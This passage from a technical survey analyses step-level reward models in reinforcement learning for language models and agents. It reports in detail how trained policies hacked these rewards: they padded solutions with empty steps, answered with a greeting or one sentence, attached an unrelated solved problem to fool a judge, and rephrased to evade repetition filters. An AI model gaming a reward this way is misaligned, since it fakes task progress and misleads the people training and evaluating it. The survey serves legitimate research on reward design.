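DeepSeek's claim that a learned step judge inevitably leads to reward hacking is too strong. Its account of its failed experiments includes no measurements, and Setlur and colleagues trained policies successfully with a learned step judge. But R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts, more than 16 times as many as theirs, and training at that scale gives a policy many more chances to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

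Reward hacking can also occur with judges that score only finished answers. DeepSeek avoided all learned judges for reasoning problems, including judges of this kind. It did use learned judges of helpfulness and safety for R1, because no program can check those qualities. These judges scored completed responses, but DeepSeek used their preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, having found that longer use could lead to hacking. DeepSeek's evidence is therefore mostly a case against learned judges, and only partly a case against judging unfinished work.

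DeepSeek also tried *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method from game-playing programs that explores many continuations of an unfinished answer and uses a value network to decide which to pursue. A language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves, so DeepSeek limited how many the search explored from each point. With that limit, the search could settle on mediocre solutions, and DeepSeek could not train the value network well enough for the model to keep improving.

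DeepSeek also compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ set to 0.95, which lets the value network's errors bias the credit, but nearly matched it with λ set to 1. DeepSeek expects the problem to be worse for long reasoning, since a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

R1-Zero also provides a small counterexample to the negative alignment tax. Its reasoning often mixed English and Chinese, which people found hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, a crude form of feedback on reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

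### Two experiments with known steps

Much of DeepSeek's argument depends on steps being difficult to judge. Researchers can avoid that difficulty by generating problems from a known structure, so that a program can check every intermediate result. Two teams did this in late 2025. One found step rewards helpful, while the other could not get them to work.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic word problems from graphs that record which quantities depend on which. A typical problem asks for the number of animals in a zoo. They first trained models with 100 million parameters on problems that need 2 to 10 operations, then used GRPO on problems that need 11 to 14, and tested the models on problems that need up to 20.

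A program converted each finished solution into a graph and compared it with the correct graph, including each quantity's value and dependencies. The team tried rewarding the final answer only if every step passed, as well as weighted mixtures such as 0.2 times the answer score plus 0.8 times the share of correct steps. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, adding step checks raised single-attempt accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4 to 5 percent and reduced errors in the structure of the models' solutions.

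The mixture can rank a solution with a wrong answer above one with a right answer. A solution with nine of ten steps right but a wrong answer scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one with the right answer but only half its steps right scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. Both score zero under the strict rule.

The test, like the strict training rule, counted a solution as correct only if all its steps were right, so it favoured the model trained with that rule over one rewarded for answers alone. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from better working behind the same final answers. That is still an improvement, and it matches what the DeepMind team found, but it doesn't establish that step feedback produces more right answers. The program also scored only finished solutions, so the experiment tests a stricter final check more than it tests feedback on work in progress.

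In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) wanted models to say so when a question has no answer. They used two sets of problems. One uses chains of logical rules, and the other describes the prices of restaurant dishes through a chain of equations, such as two poke bowls costing 18 dollars more than a carbonara. The team removed a necessary equation from half of these restaurant problems, so the right response to that half is "Unknown".

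Training on final results failed badly on the price problems. All three models tested, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half of the problems. GRPO can't correct this because it compares attempts at the same problem. If every attempt is "Unknown", they all get the same reward, so none is reinforced or discouraged.

Step rewards should break such ties, since an attempt that works out four prices would score higher than one that works out two. The team tried splitting the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit markers. It scored the steps with a language model, a program that matched intermediate values, and a measure of the model's uncertainty. It rewarded the reasoning separately from the answer and also tried weighted mixtures. None of these gave a useful learning signal for any model on either set of problems.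 The team adds that even a plausible step reward for one kind of problem would not carry over to the other.

Other changes did work. The table gives accuracy on the price problems.

| Training | 3-billion model | 1.7-billion model | 1.7-billion model, answerable problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on final results | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 53.7% | 66.5% | 33.3% |
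| GRPO, easier problems first | 94.1% | 97.1% | 94.9% |
| GRPO with a correct solution added to each group | 65.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Exact knowledge of the right steps, which most trainers lack, may be necessary for a safe step reward, but it evidently isn't sufficient. Zhang, Neubig and Yue had this knowledge, but so did Liu and colleagues, who also generated their problems and knew every correct intermediate value. It therefore doesn't explain why the two studies got different results. One of the rewards that failed in Liu and colleagues' study used the correct values directly.

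The models' starting ability is a more likely explanation. The zoo models had trained on billions of words of similar problems and could already solve some of the 11-to-14-operation problems in 128 tries, so step checks refined an existing skill. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, before training, solved fewer than 1% of the answerable price problems. Once it had practised on problems with 5 prices instead of 15, final-result rewards alone were enough. The smallest model never began to improve, even with the easier problems, and step rewards failed for it too.

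This explanation seems to conflict with the theory. Ren and Xie's result suggests that step feedback should help most when a policy almost never succeeds, as on the price problems. But their learner can try every option and record which ones are right. If a language model rarely writes a correct fourth step, a step judge has little to reward. The model could also collect points for a few easy prices and keep answering "Unknown".

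Liu and colleagues report the failure in an appendix without any figures, so the cause could also be a badly chosen weight or a program that missed correct values because the model wrote them in an unexpected form. Their most successful method for the 1.7-billion-parameter model also used the known steps, but gave them to the policy as a complete example to learn from. This is closer to what the DeepMind team did with human solutions than to scoring a policy's own steps.

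Some researchers are trying to obtain exact step checks outside generated puzzles. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a judge of proofs in ordinary language. This removes the need for human step labels, but the judge is still a learned model that a policy might exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* avoids a learned judge by having the policy build programs from components with declared input and output types. A computer can check these types at every step. The check can confirm that a component returned a date where the next one needs a date, but it would not catch a wrong date.

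## Experiments in which models exploited step scores

DeepSeek blamed reward hacking for its failure with process reward models but published no measurements of the hacking. Three other studies recorded it in detail. In each, a policy earned rising scores from a judge that graded its steps, without solving more problems. What the policy learned to write depended on what the judge graded and on how the trainer combined the scores into a reward.

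### Paying for every step

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model trained on rollout labels awarded up to 1 point for each step.

The table gives accuracy on MATH. "Greedy" means the model always writes its most probable next token, and "sampled" means it chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities.

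| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Right answers and an outcome reward model | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Right answers and step scores, after 1 pass through the problems | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Right answers and normalised step scores, after 2 passes | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| The same, after 5 passes | 12.4% | 12.8% |

Adding the outcome reward model changed almost nothing, probably because the trainer already had a real check of the answer. Adding step scores left the model worse than before training. Its solutions grew longer and contained more and more steps, until some steps consisted of one word or an emoji.

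In one sample, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96 although they contain no mathematics. Much later it wrote the steps "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The attempt earned a total return of 146. Since a step can earn at most 1 point and a right answer 5, the attempt must have had more than 140 steps.

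The judge gave the emptiest steps low scores, but even a low score added to the total reward. Seven steps scored at 0.15 add up to more reward than one perfect step, and 34 of them add up to more than a right answer.

The high scores for the opening steps are also defensible, because the rollout labels record whether a model can still reach the right answer from a prefix, and writing "Understand pattern" leaves the problem as solvable as before. The trouble came from summing these scores, which leads to the double counting that Jia and colleagues describe.

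*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, its responses became extremely long and repeated the same critiques, while the process reward rose and the outcome reward fell.

### Two repairs, Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues first tried familiar remedies on solutions they had padded by hand, either by inserting lines such as "Step done", repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the last sentence. When they penalized each step, the solutions with extra steps still scored higher than the original. A solution with enough copies of the last sentence also scored higher than the original, both under the penalty and when they divided the scores by the number of steps.

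Their first new method, *Clip*, chooses a threshold η and replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0).

With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.2 gets a reward of -0.5. Because no step can get a positive reward, a model can't raise its total by adding unnecessary steps.

*Delta* pays for differences between neighbouring scores. If a solution has K steps and the judge gives step k the score rₖ, the payment for step k is rₖ − rₖ₊₁. The next-to-last step receives its whole score, and the last step receives nothing from the judge because the answer check already covers it. An invented solution with four steps illustrates this:

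| Step | Judge's score | Delta's payment | This and all later payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 (answer) | not used | 0 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the later scores cancel. Adding a hundred empty steps in the middle would not change the total.

Both methods stopped the decline. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.3 percent accuracy with greedy answers and 28.4 percent with sampled ones under Clip, 30.7 and 28.0 percent under Delta, and 31.4 and 28.2 percent under both together. Gao and colleagues then tested the combination on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. With the decline stopped, the step scores improved only a little on rewarding right answers alone. Sampled accuracy on MATH rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and the change in greedy accuracy ranged from a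 loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested a different fix on a video-editing agent. With a fixed weight on the process reward, the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this, but the agent's average score was only slightly higher than with training on outcomes alone (0.568 against 0.559).

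### Why Delta is not potential-based shaping

Delta can change which policy is best, unlike the potential-based rewards it resembles. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return from a given starting state. Delta instead adds the score of the first step, which the policy writes, so a policy can get more reward by opening with something the judge scores highly. With Gao and colleagues' weights, raising the first step's score from 0.80 to 0.98 adds as much reward as a 3.6-percentage-point gain in accuracy. This incentive is limited because the first score can't exceed 1.

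Delta also assigns rewards differently from potential-based shaping, in which a step's reward comes from comparing the prefix after the step with the prefix before it. Delta's reward for step 2 depends on the score of step 3, which the policy has not yet written. PPO credits a step with its own reward and the later ones, so subtracting step 3's score from step 2's reward does not reduce step 3's credit. Each step's credit is therefore its own score, as the last column of the table shows. Gao and colleagues derive this result and point out that the scores of later steps cannot affect a step's credit.

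The drawback of Delta is that the judge's errors no longer cancel. If the judge scored the multiplied-out equation in the algebra example at 0.90 instead of 0.10, that step would get 0.80 too much credit.

A small incentive to pad also remains. Suppose the policy is ready to give the right answer. Answering now earns 5, while writing an empty step first earns that step's score plus the same 5 later. The total over the whole attempt is no higher, but the update still favours the empty step at that point. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive because no clipped score is above zero. This is a good reason to combine them, even though the measured advantage is small.

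*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a simple example of why it is not enough to prove that step rewards cancel in total. If a trainer credits one token with +1 and the next with −1, the total is zero, but the update still makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. The trainer therefore also has to check what each step receives.

### Using the lowest score instead of the sum

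Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute this exploitation to adding up the step scores. They note that developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions often judge each solution by its lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that score as its credit, and later steps receive none.

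Their judge was trained on the human labels in PRM800K, which mark whether each step is correct, and it gives wrong steps negative scores. Suppose it scores an attempt at the algebra problem as follows, with credits shown before the trainer subtracts a baseline.

| Step | Judge's score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (restates the problem) | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
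| 2 (proposes to substitute u) | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 (factors the new equation wrongly) | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 4 (gives a wrong answer) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum encourages the two steps that prepare the work and discourages the two that try to do it. A policy can respond by preparing forever. The minimum discourages everything up to the mistake, including the sound opening, much as a check of the final answer would. (PURE in fact uses a weighted average that strongly favours low scores. In this example the worst step gets about 95 percent of the weight.)

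Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. When they summed the step scores for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training collapsed at update 25, even in a run that also checked some final answers. Average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems fell from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent by update 80. Runs that used the minimum step score instead of the sum stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

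The next table gives average accuracy on the same five sets. In the last row, the team checked final answers for only a tenth of the problems and used step scores throughout.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Verifiable rewards | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores, minimum | 45.6% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, minimum, with 10% verifiable rewards | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

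Step scores alone did about as well as verifiable rewards. (Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3 for the middle model, but the five results behind it average 48.3.) Methods that used step scores also needed about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems.

Adding a few verifiable rewards helped all three models, but most of the lead in the headline figure of 53.3 percent came from one small test, AMC23. The middle model solved 33 of the 40 problems on that test with the mixed rewards and 24 with either kind of reward alone. On the other four tests, the mixture beat verifiable rewards alone by only 0.6 points on average. The gain was broader for Qwen2.5-7B, at 3.5 points on those four tests.

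All these scores come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so they don't reflect any decline later in training.

### What the policies did instead of solving problems

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking. Summing step scores encourages the first, thinking without solving. One model, asked to compute a trigonometric expression, listed seven steps, such as rewriting terms with identities and combining the results, but never did the calculation. Each proposed step was sound, so a judge checking for correctness would find no errors.

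The second kind came from the baseline, the average step score of the other attempts, which one version of the method subtracted once for every step. Suppose this average is 0.1 and two solutions each score 0.6 overall. The first step of a ten-step solution receives 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, while a solution written as one long step receives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The program recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. The team fixed this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length instead of the actual length.

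In the third kind, the model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This happened in every run that used step scores alone, even with the minimum. In the run with the middle model, it began at update 270, when the share of correct answers fell sharply while the judge's scores rose.

An invented comparison shows why the minimum prevents padding but allows this.

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Lowest score |
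|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| The same with six empty steps | the same, and six at 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Solution with a mistake | 0.9, −0.5, −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| "Thank you" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Neither summing the step scores nor taking their minimum rewards the policy for finishing the task. A policy rewarded by the sum writes too much, because another step with a positive score always raises the reward. When the reward is the minimum, another step can never raise it and may lower it, so the safest option is to write almost nothing.

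The judge can't easily supply this missing requirement. It reads from left to right and scores each step from what came before, so its score for "Thank you" doesn't reflect the fact that nothing follows. The phrase would be harmless as the opening of a longer answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore added verifiable rewards, which give nothing for an empty answer.

The mixture also failed when the team doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B. Training was stable until update 360. Then some long, highly repetitive responses passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from responses that a program recognised as repetitive helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words. More generally, penalising a behaviour in a model's visible reasoning can teach the model to hide the behaviour rather than stop it.

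Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that other ways of combining step scores can also be exploited. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with judges that write out their verdicts. When 40 percent of the reward was the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many small ones. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39. If one step in each version is wrong, the share of correct steps rises from 94.7 to 97.4 percent, although the mathematics is no better. When the team instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step.

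Their successful method rewarded only the judge's final verdict on the complete solution, and even this needed strict format rules. Without them, the model attached an unrelated problem that it could solve, the judge approved that one, and test accuracy fell almost to zero. With them, the best judge raised average accuracy on six tests to 47.4 percent, versus 43.9 percent for verifiable rewards. A learned judge can therefore be a good training signal for hundreds of updates. But this judge read each solution to the end before the model received any reward, so its success is only weak evidence about feedback on unfinished work.

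### Training on step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems. The only reward came from a process reward model, with no check of final answers. They ran the experiment with two of these reward models, which had learned to score different things.

The first judge, a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, estimates the chance of success, and the reward was its estimate after the last step. That reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning. A judge this small probably can't solve AIME problems itself, so it has to predict success partly from what successful solutions usually look like, which a policy can learn to imitate.

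To measure how much of the gain came from wording, the team had solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing their mathematics.

| Solutions | Average score from the Skywork judge |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing the solutions removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43 percent. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style and the remaining 57 percent to content. But that content was rarely correct, since accuracy barely moved on the problems the policy trained on. The remaining gain shows only that the judge was also responding to something other than wording, perhaps the length or structure of the solution. They also don't report how much rephrasing lowers the score of the untrained model's solutions, so it is unclear whether rephrasing lowers scores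 even without training.

The second judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is used to find the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score of any step. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no errors, so the judge correctly gave it a high score, and the policy was rewarded without doing any mathematics. This is the third kind of hacking described in PURE, which used a different judge and training algorithm.

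GRPO also makes such a collapse hard to escape, as it did for the models that always answered "Unknown", because identical attempts earn identical rewards. Adding a check of final answers after the collapse wouldn't help, because every attempt would fail it, so the check has to be there from the start.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) repeats Cheng and colleagues' claim that summing step scores is a primary cause of reward hacking with step judges. It can't be the only cause, because neither of Tiwari and colleagues' rewards summed them.

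However, the experiment was an unusually hard test for the judges. The policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems (an accuracy of 3 to 4 percent on AIME 2024 is about one problem out of 30). It therefore rarely produced a good solution for a judge to reward, and imitating a good solution was much easier than writing one. The study also had no comparison run with verifiable rewards, which might have taught this policy very little as well. It shows that a policy can exploit these judges when nothing else restrains it, but not how often this would happen in training that also checks answers.

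Other results suggest that size alone doesn't explain the failure. Cheng and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, which was trained on easier problems, improved from 33.5 to 40.3 percent with step scores alone. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a model of the same kind reached 4 percent higher accuracy when trained with a judge that had learned without step labels than when trained with verifiable rewards. A judge that had learned from correct step labels on the same solutions led to faster and more severe hacking. Hacking was rarer with the judge trained without labels, but it still occurred.

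### Why tests on fixed solutions missed the problem

Before training any policy, Tiwari and colleagues tested the two kinds of judge on altered solutions from ProcessBench. Some changes affected only the wording, and others made the solution wrong or unrelated to the question. The table gives the average change in score for the Qwen judge and a larger Skywork judge with 7 billion parameters.

| Change | Qwen judge | Skywork judge |
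|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Question's numbers changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both judges gave nearly the same scores when only the wording changed, as they should. They were less consistent about changes of substance. The Skywork judge barely changed its scores for unfounded assumptions, perhaps partly because it is meant to estimate the chance of a right answer, and an assumption that plays no role in the calculation doesn't reduce that chance. The results for replaced questions are unclear. The averages suggest that the Qwen judge lowered its scores more, but Tiwari and colleagues describe the Skywork judge as reliable and say the Qwen judge mostly missed the mismatch.

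They conclude that current process reward models detect fluent writing and don't verify reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen judge, which lowered its score by about 0.8 on average when the numbers no longer matched or the reasoning contained a false assumption. It failed in training because the policy's outputs contained no reasoning to verify.

The tests also did not predict how much style would affect scores after training. Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the Skywork judge's score by 0.02 on average, but rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered it by 0.17. Part of this difference could come from the judges' sizes, because the tests used the 7-billion-parameter version and the training run used the smaller one. Training should also contribute to the difference, because phrases that a particular judge overrates raise the reward, so the policy learns to use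 them. Ordinary solutions contain few such phrases, so rewording removes little.

Higher scores on ProcessBench did not make a judge safer either. The Qwen judge scores 73.5 on the benchmark, while Rahman and colleagues list a score of 36.4 for a Skywork judge of the size that Tiwari and colleagues used in training. Yet the policy trained with the Qwen judge collapsed sooner and more completely than the one trained with the Skywork judge. Cheng and colleagues' judge scored 57.5, slightly above the best process reward model in the original benchmark, but every policy trained on its scores alone eventually stopped solving problems.

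Rahman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training two judges from the same base model with labels from the same source. One judge gives only a verdict on each step, and the other explains its reasoning first. They then trained a policy with each judge. The accuracy in the table is each policy's average over six sets of problems.

| Judge | F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy of the trained policy |
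|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 67.5 | 44.1% |
| Explanations and verdicts | 65.7 | 47.4% |

The judge with the lower test score was the better training signal. The difference in test scores is small, so this is weak evidence that the two measures conflict, but it shows that a ProcessBench score isn't enough to choose a judge for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for judges of whole answers. In its experiments, benchmark accuracy was necessary for good training results but not sufficient, because the results also depended on the training setup.

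The solutions in ProcessBench come from models that were trying to solve the problems, so none of them just greets the reader and stops. Even if one did, the benchmark's scoring would count approval of the greeting as correct, since the greeting contains no error. A judge could therefore earn a perfect score on the test and still reward an empty answer. Making the judge better at finding errors would not fix this. The trainer has to add a reward for progress or for the finished result.

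Tiwari and colleagues recommend testing a judge before relying on it, by training a policy against it and comparing its scores with real accuracy throughout. A run of 100 updates would have revealed the problem with the Qwen judge but missed the failure in PURE, which began at update 270. It would also have missed a failure in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, where a judge of final answers worked well for 400 updates before the policy learned to attach problems it had already solved. In June 2026, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* still described using process reward models in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

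## Experiments that reward partial progress in long agent tasks

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem in a few dozen steps at most, but agents often work for much longer. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a set of simulated banking assignments, Google's Gemini 4 Argon typically made about 150 tool calls on an assignment given in a single message. Another model made 874 calls in one attempt.

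On hard tasks of this length, every attempt may fail, and GRPO then has no signal to learn from. If an agent succeeds once in 100 tries, a group of eight attempts has a 92 percent chance of containing no successes, and a group of 24 has a 79 percent chance. A trainer can discard such groups and sample new ones, but this wastes most of the computation and means training mainly on the easier tasks. Rewarding partial progress would let the agent learn from its failures, as long as the progress score is hard to exploit.

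### Progress measured against a hidden answer

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, avoided learned judges by building each task backwards from its solution. A program first creates a complete, correct data set, such as a shop's customers, products and sales. It then damages the files in known ways, for example by duplicating records, and the agent has to repair them. After every turn, a second program can compare the agent's files with the undamaged data. The team made 1,170 of these tasks in seven fields, including software engineering, security and quantum computing.

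The progress score, or potential, runs from 0 to 1. In the shop task, the agent must turn six months of messy sales data into a clean database. The scoring program checks nine items, including the structure of the tables, the sales records, the links between tables and the monthly totals. Each item has a weight, and no item can score higher than those it depends on. If the totals are perfect but the sales records behind them score 0.4, the totals also count as 0.4.

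Each turn earns 0.25 times the change in potential, and an attempt that passes the final check earns 1 more point. Losing progress therefore subtracts as many points as making it added. If the agent overwrites a good table and the potential falls from 0.69 to 0.26, that turn receives about −0.11 points, and repairing the table earns them back.

Hu and colleagues also tried 14 ways of cheating on every task, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, and kept only the tasks where every cheat scored zero. An agent trained on this score therefore can't succeed by doing nothing, unlike the policies in mathematics that succeeded by writing only a greeting.

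### What an agent learns when every attempt fails

The shaping theorem requires the potential to be zero when an attempt ends. Hu and colleagues break this rule because it would give every failed attempt the same total reward, and they want a near miss to earn more than an early failure.

Suppose four attempts at the shop task all fail. The potentials below are levels the team observed on this task, but the attempts are invented.

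| Attempt | Final potential | Reward for the final result only | Shaping with zero potential at the end | TEV's reward | TEV's reward minus the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the files and stops | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.013 | −0.066 |
| Partly fills every table | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0.065 | −0.014 |
| Completes the sales records | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.173 | +0.094 |
| Completes them, then overwrites them | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0.065 | −0.014 |

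Only TEV's reward distinguishes the attempts. The agent learns to act more like it did in the third attempt, although the group contains no evidence that this leads to a pass. If the trainer also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, as GRPO normally does, the weight of 0.25 cancels out and the progress score alone determines what the agent learns. Hu and colleagues accept this because their score measures progress towards a known right answer. They cite an experiment in which agents collapsed when only a badly aligned bonus distinguished the failed attempts.

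Even an exact score can reward the wrong habits. The team checked that the potential rises along a reference solution, but an agent might sensibly spend most of its time diagnosing the damage before writing any output. If it ran out of time first, it would score no better than an agent that had done nothing. The score also does not depend on whether the agent submits its work. In one group of eight attempts, an agent built the complete database but never submitted it, so it earned 0.25 instead of 1.25. Across 12 versions of the shop task, a trained 27-billion-parameter model failed all 96 attempts, as did the untrained model.

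Once some attempts pass, the final check counts for much more. A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so any pass scores higher than any failure. But as with SHAPE's length penalty, this rule for single attempts doesn't extend to policies that pass only some of the time.

Suppose one policy passes 20 percent of the time and its failures have an average potential of 0.1. Its average reward is 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.27. A policy that passes only 10 percent of the time, but whose failures average 0.9, earns about 0.33, so training favours the policy that succeeds half as often. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. That limit helps little on hard tasks, where most pass rates are below 20 percent.

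### Results against training on final results

To test the reward itself, the team trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways on 264 of the easier tasks. They then gave each version five attempts at each of 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test written by experts.

| Training | Average score | Attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once | GPU-hours per update |
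|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Final result only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Potential after each turn, ignoring later rewards | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |
| Change in potential, one baseline for all turns | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| Change in potential, separate baseline for each turn (TEV) | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |

TEV raised the average score, which includes partial credit, by 0.04 over training on final results. The evidence that it helps agents finish tasks is much weaker. Agents trained with TEV passed about one more attempt in 90, and they solved two of the 18 tasks (11 percent) instead of one.

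The saving in computation is clearer. Each TEV update took little more than half as much computation as an update in the run that used only final results. That run probably needed more because it had to discard and replace groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, while TEV could learn from most of them.

Rewarding the potential itself, as in the third row, achieved an equally good average score, but it rewarded the agent for the same progress again on every turn. Hu and colleagues found that more of these attempts ran out of room before the agent submitted anything.

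The larger models improved more. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model went from passing 12 percent of attempts on the same 18 exam tasks to passing 16 percent. It also rose from 9 to 14 percent and from 4 to 10 percent on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. GLM-5.3-Flash, a bigger model, rose from 20 to 27 percent and from 29 to 37 percent on the Terminal-Bench tasks. These comparisons are with untrained models, so the gains could come from the new tasks as much as from the progress reward. The Qwen model solved five of the 18 exam tasks at least once in five attempts, as many as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but those two models each passed 28 percent of single attempts, compared with its 16 percent.

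### Progress judged by language models

Most real tasks have no hidden answer to compare with. Two teams instead relied on what language models had already learned about how tasks usually proceed.

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms to do tasks such as lifting a peg upright. GPT-4o divided each task into subtasks, such as moving to an object and grasping it, and wrote a program that calculates progress from the robot's state. Training doesn't need GPT-4o after that. The reward combines a bonus for success with the theorem's shaping formula, using the progress score as the potential. They claim that this leaves the best policy unchanged.

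The reward meets two of the theorem's conditions, since the potential is a fixed function of the state and the discount matches the learner's. But the formula doesn't set the potential to zero at the last step, as it should. This may do no harm if the learner treats a time limit as an interruption and estimates the reward it would have earned afterward. If it treats the time limit as the end of the task, it keeps the credit for partial progress, and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

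Suppose a robot holds a peg just above a hole, with a progress score of 0.9. If it tries to insert the peg, it succeeds 30 percent of the time, which raises progress to 1 and earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise it drops the peg and progress falls to 0.2. Ignoring the discount and the starting potential, trying is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.74 on average, while holding still until time runs out is worth 0.9, so the robot learns not to try. With TEV's weight of 0.25 on progress, trying would be worth 0.41 and waiting 0.225, so a small weight can prevent this problem even when the leftover remains.

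The paper also cites Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values to explain why its method learns quickly. That result concerns learners that keep a table of Q-values, but the robots used neural networks. The method reached nearly 100 percent success on two tasks where the comparison methods stayed below 15 percent, but these results don't test whether the best policy is unchanged.

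Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, used a language model as a judge throughout training. Their agents did household chores in ALFWorld and school science experiments in ScienceWorld, both text-based worlds. For each task, a model read one successful demonstration and wrote a list of milestones with scores, such as 0.10 for finding a cup, 0.25 for picking it up and 0.40 for carrying it to the sink. During training, the judge read the agent's history and chose the milestone the agent had reached.

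Seven language models correctly identified which of two attempts had got further 93 percent of the time on average. They were less accurate at placing an attempt on the right milestone, averaging 75 percent. Qwen3-VL-32B, which judged the training runs, was right 87 percent of the time in ALFWorld and 70 percent in ScienceWorld.

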